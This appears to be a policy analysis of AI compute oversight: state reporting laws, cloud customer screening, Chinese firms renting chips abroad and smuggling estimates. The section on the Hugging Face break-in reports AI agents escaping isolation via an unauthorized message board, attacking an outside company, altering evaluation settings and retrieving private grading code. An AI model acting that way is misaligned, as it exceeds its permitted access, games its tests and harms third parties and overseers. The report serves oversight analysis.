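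California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which may matter more than the companies' own reports.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with similar duties and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. In November 2026, the trade publication The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* that the state had opened registration for large frontier developers. New York will therefore get the names from the developers themselves. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, adds an annual independent audit from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

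All of these duties apply to the developer regardless of whose chips it uses. Google and Meta have to comply when they use their own chips, just as OpenAI does when it uses Microsoft's. A rule about cloud customers would cover a company's use of its own chips only if it treated that use as a sale.

However, most of what regulators learn this way comes from the developer itself. Until the Illinois audits start in 2028, a regulator who doubts a developer's account will have few ways to test it. Defenders of cloud oversight have answers to this problem, but they have little to do with checking identities.

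### What provider records could add

Proposals for screening usually combine identity checks, which happen mostly when the contract begins, with workload reporting, which tells the government how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Screening a shell company requires both, because usage figures mean little without knowing whose they are. Because OpenAI's identity is already known, any benefit from screening it has to come from the usage figures.

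Those figures are not public. Epoch AI, using all the evidence it could find, estimated Anthropic's compute at between 842,000 and 1.72 million H100e, a twofold range. Amazon and Google, the company's main suppliers, could have resolved most of that uncertainty from their billing records. A government that wanted to know how fast the leading developers were expanding could learn far more from cloud providers than from news reports.

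The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wider still, at factors of about 2.5 and 2.7, and no outside provider holds their records. Reports from cloud companies would be most informative about the developers that outsiders already understand best.

#### Checking a developer's own reports

A regulator can use a small customer's total chip-hours to catch a false report of how much compute the customer used to train a model. This check would rarely work on OpenAI, because its total is high enough to be consistent with almost any report. A fleet of 1.74 million H100e supplies about 42 million chip-hours a day, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million, so the whole fleet could finish one in under two days.

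Other work takes up the rest of the year. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that serving customers took less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Downing's figures come from the prospectus, so investors already get the rough split between research and service that Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably infer from outside.

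A regulator would also have to combine several providers' records. Forlini describes software that Anthropic has written to assign its work to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies. Amazon and SpaceX each see only the work that Anthropic runs with them, so only Anthropic can add up its total compute use without help.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which would do the monitoring, have all invested in Anthropic, buy its models and sell competing ones. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its suppliers could "gain insight" into its business. Requiring them to report its workloads in detail would give them a legal reason to look more closely at a competitor, while their stakes in Anthropic might make them slow to report anything damaging. Total chip-hours are safer to request because they reveal less.

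#### Finding an undeclared run

Provider records might instead reveal a large training run that the developer had kept quiet about, depending on the run's size. A run of 10^26 FLOP occupies about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. That is 1.7 percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so the run would not stand out from the company's experiments. A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly what the old growth trend would imply for the end of 2026, needs well over a million H100s for the same period, or two thirds of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. A provider could hardly miss a job that large.

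Calling a training run "undeclared" also assumes that the developer had a duty to declare it. President Biden's executive order imposed that duty on American developers, but President Trump revoked the order. The European duty to notify applies to companies that put models on the European market, so a developer that trains a model only for its own researchers might argue that it is exempt. California's law covers a developer from the start of training but does not require it to announce the run. An American cloud company could therefore discover an enormous training run that no official knew about, report it, and find that nobody had broken any American law. The report would still be useful as a warning if officials had some idea of how to respond.

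A developer takes a greater risk in making a false statement if a cloud provider's records could contradict it, even when nobody has yet compared the two. Retained records would also help investigators after an accident, when they know which weeks and which cluster to ask about and the total size of the fleet no longer matters. Both advantages depend on providers keeping logs for long enough, but neither requires them to verify the identity of a well-known customer such as OpenAI.

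#### Cutting the supply

A provider can also cut off a customer's access, and the leading renters are vulnerable to that. In a draft prospectus that KSL quotes, Anthropic told prospective investors that its business could suffer if other companies "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its access to compute.

Commercial contracts don't allow a quick shutdown. According to Cape Fear Advisors, neither side can give notice to end the SpaceX agreements until early 2027, and the notice period is then 90 days. The agreements with Google and Amazon commit Anthropic to years of payments. In any case, a government would need the legal power to order a shutdown, which customer screening does not provide. The "special measures" in the 2024 draft were aimed at foreign customers.

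It would also need a reason to go through the provider. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies with offices in San Francisco, so a court can order them directly to stop a training run. Going to the provider makes sense if the developer defies the order, or if its staff have lost control of their own systems and somebody outside has to turn off the machines. Both cases are extreme, but they are among those that people worried about advanced AI have in mind.

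In an emergency shutdown, a cloud company that cannot see what its customer is running may be unable to stop a dangerous experiment without also stopping the service that millions of people use. Anthropic spreads its work over several suppliers, so switching off one would slow it down but not stop it. A full shutdown would require officials to reach Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX at about the same time, with an accurate list of which clusters were Anthropic's. Keeping that list current is a modest, practical use for provider records, and perhaps the most convincing one.

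Reporting by cloud providers doesn't work for a developer that owns its chips. Google could tell the government about Anthropic's use of its data centers, but as a provider it would have nothing to report about its own laboratory, DeepMind. If the law covered internal use, as Heim and colleagues proposed, Google's cloud division would report on DeepMind. Both answer to the same chief executive, so the reports would lack the independence that made provider records attractive. For Google, Meta and SpaceX, a duty placed directly on the developer, with an outside auditor, seems better.

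### The break-in at Hugging Face

Serious incidents can have little to do with anything an identity check would detect, as one in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents broke into Hugging Face, an independent company whose platform developers use to share AI models. METR, an outside evaluator, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that most seemed to be trying more to find out how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

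According to OpenAI, five agents built on what others had done and went further on July 19. They ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

OpenAI was the customer, regardless of who owned the chips. Its name, address and ability to pay were in order, so a provider running every check in Egan and Heim's plan would have approved the account again the next day. Screening is meant to identify dangerous customers, but here the danger came from software that a legitimate customer was running.

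Usage reports would probably not have revealed the test either. Under the earlier assumptions about running a model, 760 H100s can run several thousand agents, so 1,200 agents would have needed less than 0.05 percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even if OpenAI's model needed ten times as much compute to run, the test would not have shown up in a monthly total. Traffic between an AI company and Hugging Face is also not suspicious in itself, because AI companies routinely download models from there.

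Someone watching the agents' messages and commands in real time could have stopped the attack, and OpenAI, the developer, was in the best position to do that. According to the Los Angeles Times, California also sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

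## Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

China's big technology companies are much closer than OpenAI or Anthropic to the kind of customer screening was designed to find. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies have responded partly by renting those chips in other countries. Outsiders know about most of these rentals only because someone told a newspaper about them.

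Chinese companies could generally rent chips legally, even in data centers inside the United States, until the US rule on remote access took effect in November 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. They therefore had little need to hide their rentals from the US government, so their behavior then is weak evidence of how well they could do so if they had to.

### The reported deals

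Most of the known capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad is in Southeast Asia. TechSpot reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been moving AI training to data centers there. An executive at a Singapore data center company called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who want the best hardware without breaking the export rules. The Carnegie Endowment reports that large cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years.

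ByteDance appears to rent the most. Its biggest project is with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. The research firm SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. According to one rough forecast, the two companies' main cluster would have the computing power of perhaps 250,000 Nvidia B300 chips by the summer of 2026. In early 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that a smaller provider, Aolani Cloud, planned to install about 36,000 B200s for another ByteDance project in Malaysia.

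Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, has a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The provider is Datasection, which has most of its Blackwell chips in Japan and Australia. According to a Financial Times report quoted by Wccftech, Tencent deals with Datasection through a third party. A check of only Datasection's immediate customer could therefore have missed Tencent.

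Tencent signed a much larger deal in 2026. Dina (2026), in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*, relays a Financial Times report that the company will use the chips in Oracle data centers outside China. ServerNews' *Tencent арендовала 100 тыс. чипов у Oracle чтобы ускорить развитие своих ИИ-систем* (2026), a Russian summary of the same report, says the lease runs for five years and covers many sites in Southeast Asia. At $7bn for 100,000 chips over five years, Tencent would pay about $1.60 per chip-hour. That would be cheap for Blackwells, so some of the chips may be older, or Tencent may have got a very good price.

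The best-documented rental is also one of the smaller ones. In a prospectus filed in September 2026 for a New York stock market listing, the British neocloud Nscale warned investors that it depended on a few large customers but did not name the largest. The Financial Times identified that customer as ByteDance, which provided nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 revenue through a Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes the documents behind the rental. One of Nscale's supporting documents, a $105 million loan agreement, mentions a cloud contract with Spring and finances 2,304 B200s in Glomfjord, Norway. The agreement doesn't name ByteDance either, so the evidence for ByteDance's link to Nscale is the newspaper's reporting.

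Nscale has since signed about $3 billion in compute-leasing deals with Chinese firms, according to unnamed sources in a Financial Times report cited by AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). ByteDance is leasing capacity in Iceland and Norway, and Tencent plans to use about 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). Nscale also discussed a deal with Alibaba, but there is no sign that the companies completed it.

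Small companies also rent chips abroad. In late 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese start-up INF Tech had access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

The table lists these deals and three involving Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models.

| Customer | Provider and place | Chips | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Data center in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | Wall Street Journal, late 2025 |
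| Tencent | Datasection, Japan | 15,000 B200s | Financial Times, late 2025 |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s, planned | Wall Street Journal, early 2026 |
| Moonshot | Unnamed, Thailand | GB300s, number unknown | White House official's allegation, July 2026 |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | 2,304 B200s | Financial Times, September 2026 |
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type unknown | Financial Times, October 2026 |
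| Moonshot | European data center | 8,000 or more, in talks | CNBC, November 2026 |
| Moonshot | Lingmeixin, Qingyang | 32 B300 servers, disputed | Bloomberg, November 2026 |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300s, planned | Financial Times, by December 1, 2026 |

The evidence for these deals is weaker than the length of the list suggests. Many of the articles about each deal repeat one newspaper's report, and the newspapers often rely on unnamed sources. Some of the chips were not yet running when the reports appeared. Still, the general picture is very unlikely to be wrong, because different newspapers found similar deals in several countries and Nscale's own filings support part of one deal.

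All these customers are commercial companies, and none of the reports shows China's military renting a cluster. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries. They may not have gotten access, though, and some may have wanted only a few dozen chips. The deals therefore establish the second premise, that the actor rents, for Chinese AI companies but not for the Chinese state.

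### Moonshot's many suppliers

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to The Next Web, the model was then the world's largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and it matched Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on several measures. Moonshot is far smaller than ByteDance or Tencent, so people wondered where it had got the chips.

Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, alleged on social media that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, which are among Nvidia's best chips, and had used GB300s in Thailand. Tom's Hardware points out that these are very different accusations. Buying the servers would have broken US law, while renting them in Thailand would probably have been legal at the time. A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed to reporters that the company could get Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it bought or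 rented them.

US officials also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. In its best-known denial, reported in a Reuters story carried by Euronext, Moonshot rejects that charge and attributes K3's performance to changes in the model's architecture. The denial neither confirms nor refutes Kratsios's claim about chips.

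Moonshot also used about 20,000 of Nvidia's older Hopper chips from Alibaba. The Next Web could not establish where the chips were, but notes that Chinese cloud companies sometimes lease restricted chips from foreign owners abroad and then rent out the capacity at home. If Alibaba did so here, the foreign owner's customer would have been Alibaba, and the owner might not have known about Moonshot. Semafor cites a report that Moonshot combined capacity from multiple cloud providers while developing K3. Egan and Heim worried about this when they described structuring, although a company short of chips would also use several providers even if it had nothing to hide.

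In November 2026, Moonshot was looking for more chips and had talked with at least one European data center about clusters of 8,000 or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, which cites CNBC. Moonshot mainly wanted the chips for inference but also asked about training. Later that month, after the US government announced its new rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

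The Indonesian deal shows a customer responding to a rule. Moonshot apparently thought it or the provider would have trouble getting around the restriction. If it had been confident of renting through a shell company, it might have kept the deal and put that company's name on the contract.

### Are the rentals too small to matter?

Each rental might still be too small to train a dangerous model. Three of the deals have chip counts precise enough to test this.

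Epoch AI counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100e. INF Tech's 2,300 B200s, for example, equal about 5,750 H100e. At the earlier rate of 3.42 × 10^19 FLOP per day for each H100e, they could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

| Cluster | H100e | FLOP in 100 days | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 5,750 | 2 × 10^25 | 7 years |
| Tencent, Japan | 37,500 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 13 months |
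| ByteDance, Malaysia | 90,000 | 3 × 10^26 | 5 months |

These figures are capacities, and nobody has reported that any of the three companies used a whole cluster for one training run. They also apply only if all the chips sit together on a fast network. Using the B200's 16-bit speed, as in the earlier conversions from FLOP to chips, would lower the figures by about a tenth but wouldn't change any of the comparisons below.

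The rentals are large by legal standards. INF Tech, a start-up little known outside the industry, could pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks and repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about two. Tencent's Japanese cluster could pass California's 10^26 threshold in 78 days, and ByteDance's cluster could pass it in about a month. All three rentals are far above the November 2026 limit of roughly 330 B200s. INF Tech's is seven times the limit, and ByteDance's is more than a hundred times the limit.

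The skeptics' case is stronger if "frontier-scale" means the scale of the largest training run in the world. If such runs have reached 4 × 10^27 FLOP, as the old growth trend would imply, ByteDance's 36,000 chips would need more than three and a half years to complete one. Tencent's 100,000 Oracle chips would take about 15 months if they were all Blackwells and over three years if they were H100s. Tencent also could not easily use them for a single run because they are spread over many sites. The Johor cluster might be the exception, because at its forecast size, the equivalent of 250,000 B300s or around 625,000 H100e, it could complete such a run in a little over six months.

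But the first premise requires only enough compute to train a model comparable with the strongest of its time, not enough to match the largest run. Kimi K3 came close to the strongest models in July 2026, and Moonshot's 20,000 Hopper chips from Alibaba could have supplied at most about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The true figure could be much lower, because the Hopper family includes the H20, a chip for the Chinese market with about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic performance. Moonshot also had other chips, so nobody outside the company can say how much compute K3 took. If the accusation of distillation is true, K3 also benefited indirectly from the compute Anthropic used for Fable.

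The claim that individual rentals are too small is therefore wrong for ByteDance and Tencent. It is more plausible for INF Tech, whose cluster would suit training a good specialized model or a model a year or two behind the best. A company could also benefit from several rentals without combining them for one training run. It could train its main model on one cluster, run experiments on another and serve users from a third, all of which would help it build the next model sooner.

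### Two attempts to measure the total

The known deals give only a minimum, since newspapers don't find every contract. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tries to estimate the rest. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria counted the compute available to China from four sources.

| Source | Estimate, H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
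| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Remote access is the largest of the four, at 36 percent of the total. It adds more than 50 percent to the compute available to China from the other three combined. By this estimate, though, all the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad would provide less compute than Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025.

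Zakaria used a Monte Carlo simulation, which relies on repeated random draws. Epoch AI used the same method to produce its intervals for the American developers. The inputs included the clusters in Southeast Asia dedicated to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, with Johor as the biggest variable. Zakaria gave INF Tech's cluster a narrow range because its chip count was known. He based the ranges for American, European and other Asian data centers on tender documents and other reports, and added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals.

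That multiplier is the weakest part. Zakaria calls the remote-access figure "the mother of all uncertainties." Researchers can check a guess about Johor against satellite pictures or power contracts, but they can't check the multiplier against a list of undiscovered rentals, because no such list can exist.

The ends of the total's range match the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures. The total would reach 4.8 million only if ChinaTalk had badly underestimated all four sources. If the errors are independent, the total is less uncertain than the table suggests. They may not be, since a company that cannot smuggle chips has more reason to rent them.

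A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for training and for serving their users. It also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, and the two analysts compared estimates only after finishing. The agreement makes the total somewhat more credible, though Corvino admits to "vibes-based guessing." But it doesn't confirm how much of the compute is abroad, because the total would hardly change if Chinese companies rented half as much as Zakaria thinks and smuggled twice as much.

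*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) instead estimates an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100e that the leading chip companies sold from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting the compute that cloud companies have set aside for American AI laboratories leaves about 11 million. Sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers, which Epoch AI groups as "Other," reduces the total to about 9 million H100e that anyone, including a Chinese company, could in principle rent.

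Based on published reports, Chinese companies rent at least 670,000 H100e. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate, and cites ChinaTalk's estimate of one million as a similar result. But the two estimates rely on many of the same news stories, so their similarity is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

King's range spans a factor of 13 because its two ends measure different things. The upper end, nine million, is the total for rent worldwide outside the American laboratories, and Chinese companies could reach it only if every other customer stopped renting. It mainly shows that the supply of rentable chips is much larger than known Chinese demand, so a customer turned away by one provider could find another. The lower end may be too low because it leaves out every deal that has stayed secret.

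Both estimates are also getting old. King published in May 2026, and news of Tencent's 100,000 Oracle chips came in October. If those chips are Blackwells, the contract covers about 250,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's allowance for Tencent's projects in Southeast Asia may already include some of this compute, so adding the contract to the million could count some chips twice.

### What the providers know

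The companies renting out the chips could narrow the range a great deal. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served companies based in China, and none would say. Nscale left ByteDance out of its prospectus even though ByteDance had provided most of its revenue. King knows of no provider that gives such figures to the US government, and says some may not track them.

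Smaller neoclouds are the biggest gap. Zakaria has heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking them for compute, but doesn't know how many of the neoclouds agreed. ChinaTalk expects mandatory reports on Chinese customers to help less with this gap than with tracing which companies are working together to build data centers, particularly in Southeast Asia.

The fifth premise, that screening gives the government new information, seems much stronger here than for the leading American laboratories. ByteDance is as famous as OpenAI, but Nscale did not name it in its filings, and outsiders still have to guess the size of its largest cluster. Officials could learn from screening where ByteDance's chips are, how many it has and when the contracts end. American intelligence agencies may already have some of this information, in which case the reports would add less. But the government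 could use the reports openly in a license decision or a court case, which it often cannot do with intelligence.

Identification also looks feasible for the larger contracts. Egan and Heim's plan would have required Nscale to ask who owned Spring, and lenders had good reason to ask too, because the loan depended on the customer paying its bills. Identification is harder when there is an intermediary, as in Tencent's arrangement with Datasection, or when a Chinese cloud company leases chips abroad and rents them out again. The provider then has to ask about its customer's customers, and may have no contractual right to an answer.

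### Whether a company can train from a distance

Renting chips abroad would matter less if Chinese companies could use them only to answer users' questions. ChinaTalk argues that latency, the delay as data travels over a network, probably prevents these companies from using remote chips for large-scale training.

The argument seems to rest on a confusion between delay within a cluster and delay between the cluster and the people using it. During training, the chips in a cluster constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections to one another, but the engineers who start and monitor the run can be anywhere. Fortune (2025), in an article about Malaysia's data centers, explains that training runs for days or weeks without rapid communication with the outside, so companies can do it thousands of miles away, wherever land and power are cheap. Latency is more of a problem for inference,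 because a user is waiting for the answer, but a fraction of a second seldom matters to someone using a chatbot.

A company can do a run entirely on a cluster in Malaysia if that cluster is large enough. Distance would be a serious obstacle if the company tried to join that cluster with one in China for a single run.

Moving the data is not very difficult either. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at around four bytes each, takes up about 60 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that in about 13 hours, or a courier could carry it on a few hard drives. The finished model is smaller. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes.

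A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article also made the latency point, and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were the more important barrier. That is plausible for some work. ByteDance could not freely send its Chinese users' viewing histories to Johor to train a recommendation system, and a developer would have the same difficulty using real conversations to improve a chatbot. The restrictions should matter less for the first and largest stage of training, which relies mostly on public text and code. A company could do that stage abroad, then bring the model home and fine-tune it on user data with its chips in China.

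Data law therefore affects which jobs a company sends abroad, and it probably makes chips rented abroad less useful than the same number at home. But it doesn't prevent large training runs abroad, and the reports about Alibaba and ByteDance suggest that companies already do some of their training there. If so, the million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate are more useful to Chinese developers than ChinaTalk believed.

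### A rental in Qingyang

The US government has at least some leverage over the non-Chinese providers in these deals. Oracle is an American company. Nscale is British and Datasection is Japanese, but both depend on Nvidia for new chips, so the US can attach conditions to what they buy. It has no such leverage over a provider in China that already has the chips.

*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 Bloomberg report on what may be such a case. According to financing documents, Moonshot signed a deal in August to rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, one of China's national computing hubs. Exporters need a license to sell those chips to China, and Bloomberg could not confirm that anyone had obtained one.

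The owner was Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a distributor of DJI drones. It had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcohol, including the spirit Maotai, and that had recently gone into AI. The documents do not show where that company got them. Lingmeixin paid with a loan of 200 million yuan, about $30 million, from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank, and offered the servers and its contract with Moonshot as security.

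Moonshot disputes the documents, saying that it has no business relationship with the owner of the servers and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Somebody may have corrected a mistake or a false claim that Lingmeixin had made to get its loan, but they may also have been trying to hide a real deal. Nvidia and Super Micro said they did no business with the companies involved.

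The price is another reason for caution. The rental was worth 432 million yuan, or $64.8 million, which Bloomberg estimated was roughly 350 percent more than the going rate in the United States. In August Moonshot could still have rented Blackwells legally in Southeast Asia. It might have paid so much more because it needed chips inside China for data it could not send abroad, or because it could not find enough chips elsewhere. A borrower trying to impress a bank would also have had a reason to exaggerate its contract's value.

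If each server has the usual eight chips, the deal covers 256 B300s, or around 640 H100e. They could perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, a little less than DeepSeek needed to train V3. The cluster is therefore much too small to train a rival to the best models of 2026, though it could fine-tune such a model or serve it to customers.

If the documents are accurate, an American screening rule would have failed at the third premise. The US government cannot order Lingmeixin to check its customers, and to cut off the company's supply, it would have to find whoever sold servers to a drinks company. The bank, however, had the names of both the borrower and the customer whose payments secured the loan.

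## Rival states and companies with clusters of their own

ChinaTalk estimates that about two thirds of the compute available to Chinese organizations is inside China, where American rules can't easily make providers screen customers. But chatbot companies, publicly funded computing centers and missile laboratories in China get their chips in different ways, so the estimate alone doesn't support skeptics' conclusion that the most dangerous rivals don't need to rent abroad.

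Commercial developers such as ByteDance and Alibaba own some clusters and rent others. State-funded computing centers own chips and often rent them out to universities and local companies, so a screening rule would treat them as providers. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) counts 14 national supercomputing centers and 60 "intelligent computing centers" in 2023. Military and intelligence bodies publish very little about their computers, and much of the public evidence concerns universities that do defense research.

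### Where the chips inside China come from

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, according to Epoch AI. These are equivalent to about 880,000 H100e, because even Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has only about half the performance of an H100. Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100e that year. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent within Epoch AI's range. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4 percent for 2026, although it assumes that Huawei makes two million chips.

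A country that far behind Nvidia can still own very large clusters. Huawei's chip output for 2026 amounts to about half the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. But a cluster of that capacity could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 48 days if its chips averaged 30 percent of their peak speed, which Huawei has reported for one well-tuned training run.

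At least one Chinese company, Meituan, which is best known for food delivery, says it used more than 50,000 domestic chips to train a model, LongCat 2.0. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the run took about 10^25 FLOP and 33 days, and considers Meituan's account technically feasible. The model is competent but well short of the best models. Cunningham also finds that Chinese chips are much better suited to running models than to training them. One Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Huawei Ascend chips in inference and eight to ten in training.

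Huawei's chips also depend on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled some of these parts and smuggled others, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei might produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia through 2028.

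This shortage may affect state-funded data centers more than private companies. According to a news item from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, China has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, so these centers would have to compete for the domestic supply.

Private companies have also bought American chips legally. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States began requiring a license for them in April 2025. Since January 2026, the United States has allowed some sales of the much more powerful H200 on a case-by-case basis.

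### Counting the smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's compute. At the upper end, China would have smuggled in more compute than it had bought legally or made at home.

Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. One starts with chips that left the legal supply chain outside China. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe diverted or missing chips totaling almost 300,000 H100e, and two cases account for about 90% of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which passed much of it on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore.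 Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

Epoch AI reduces these amounts because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of the total, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

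The other method starts with the dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the probable number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells, which ranges from about 200 to 12,000 a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI blends the distributions from the two methods to get its final estimate.

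The two results are close, but they aren't fully independent, because some of the same smugglers appear in both sets of evidence. The weakest part is the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts at 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. Either range allows totals several times apart. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. At the ratio of dollars to computing power in the Supermicro case, the gap would represent about 180,000 H100e from Malaysia alone.

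If the allegation is true, the Megaspeed case shows a weakness in customer screening. A screening rule would have trusted the company to report suspicious customers while the company itself was diverting chips. Its records might still have helped, because a gap of 50,000 between the chips a provider owns and the chips it can show an inspector would be grounds for investigation.

Not all smuggled chips go to the state. One dealer arranged a $120 million order for an electrical appliance company. Once the chips are in China, the buyer can use them or rent them to others, as Lingmeixin apparently meant to do in Qingyang.

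### DeepSeek trains at home

Skeptics can point to DeepSeek as a Chinese developer that doesn't need foreign clouds. TechRound's *Why Are AI Companies Moving AI Training Locations?* cites a Financial Times report that DeepSeek stockpiled Nvidia chips before the American bans and still trains inside China. The chips came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s, Nvidia's best chips at the time, and spent about $180 million on two data centers, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

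In July 2026, somebody leaked the minutes of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg had not verified the minutes but reported that Liang suspended a funding round partly out of frustration at the leak. That suggests the minutes are at least partly genuine. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, and that bigger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips." The Information had already reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells.

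| DeepSeek's reported chips | Status | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s | Bought by mid-2022 | 3,200 |
| 2,048 H800s | Used to train V3 in 2024 | 2,000 |
| Several thousand Blackwells | Reportedly smuggled | 7,500, if there are 3,000 |
| 16,000 Ascend 950s | Allocated by Huawei | 8,000 |
| 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | Planned | 80,000 |

Excluding the planned chips, the rows total about 21,000 H100e. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* cites a figure of about 20,000 H100s from the minutes. The match is partly luck, since "several thousand" could as easily mean 6,000, but it makes the leaked figure more believable.

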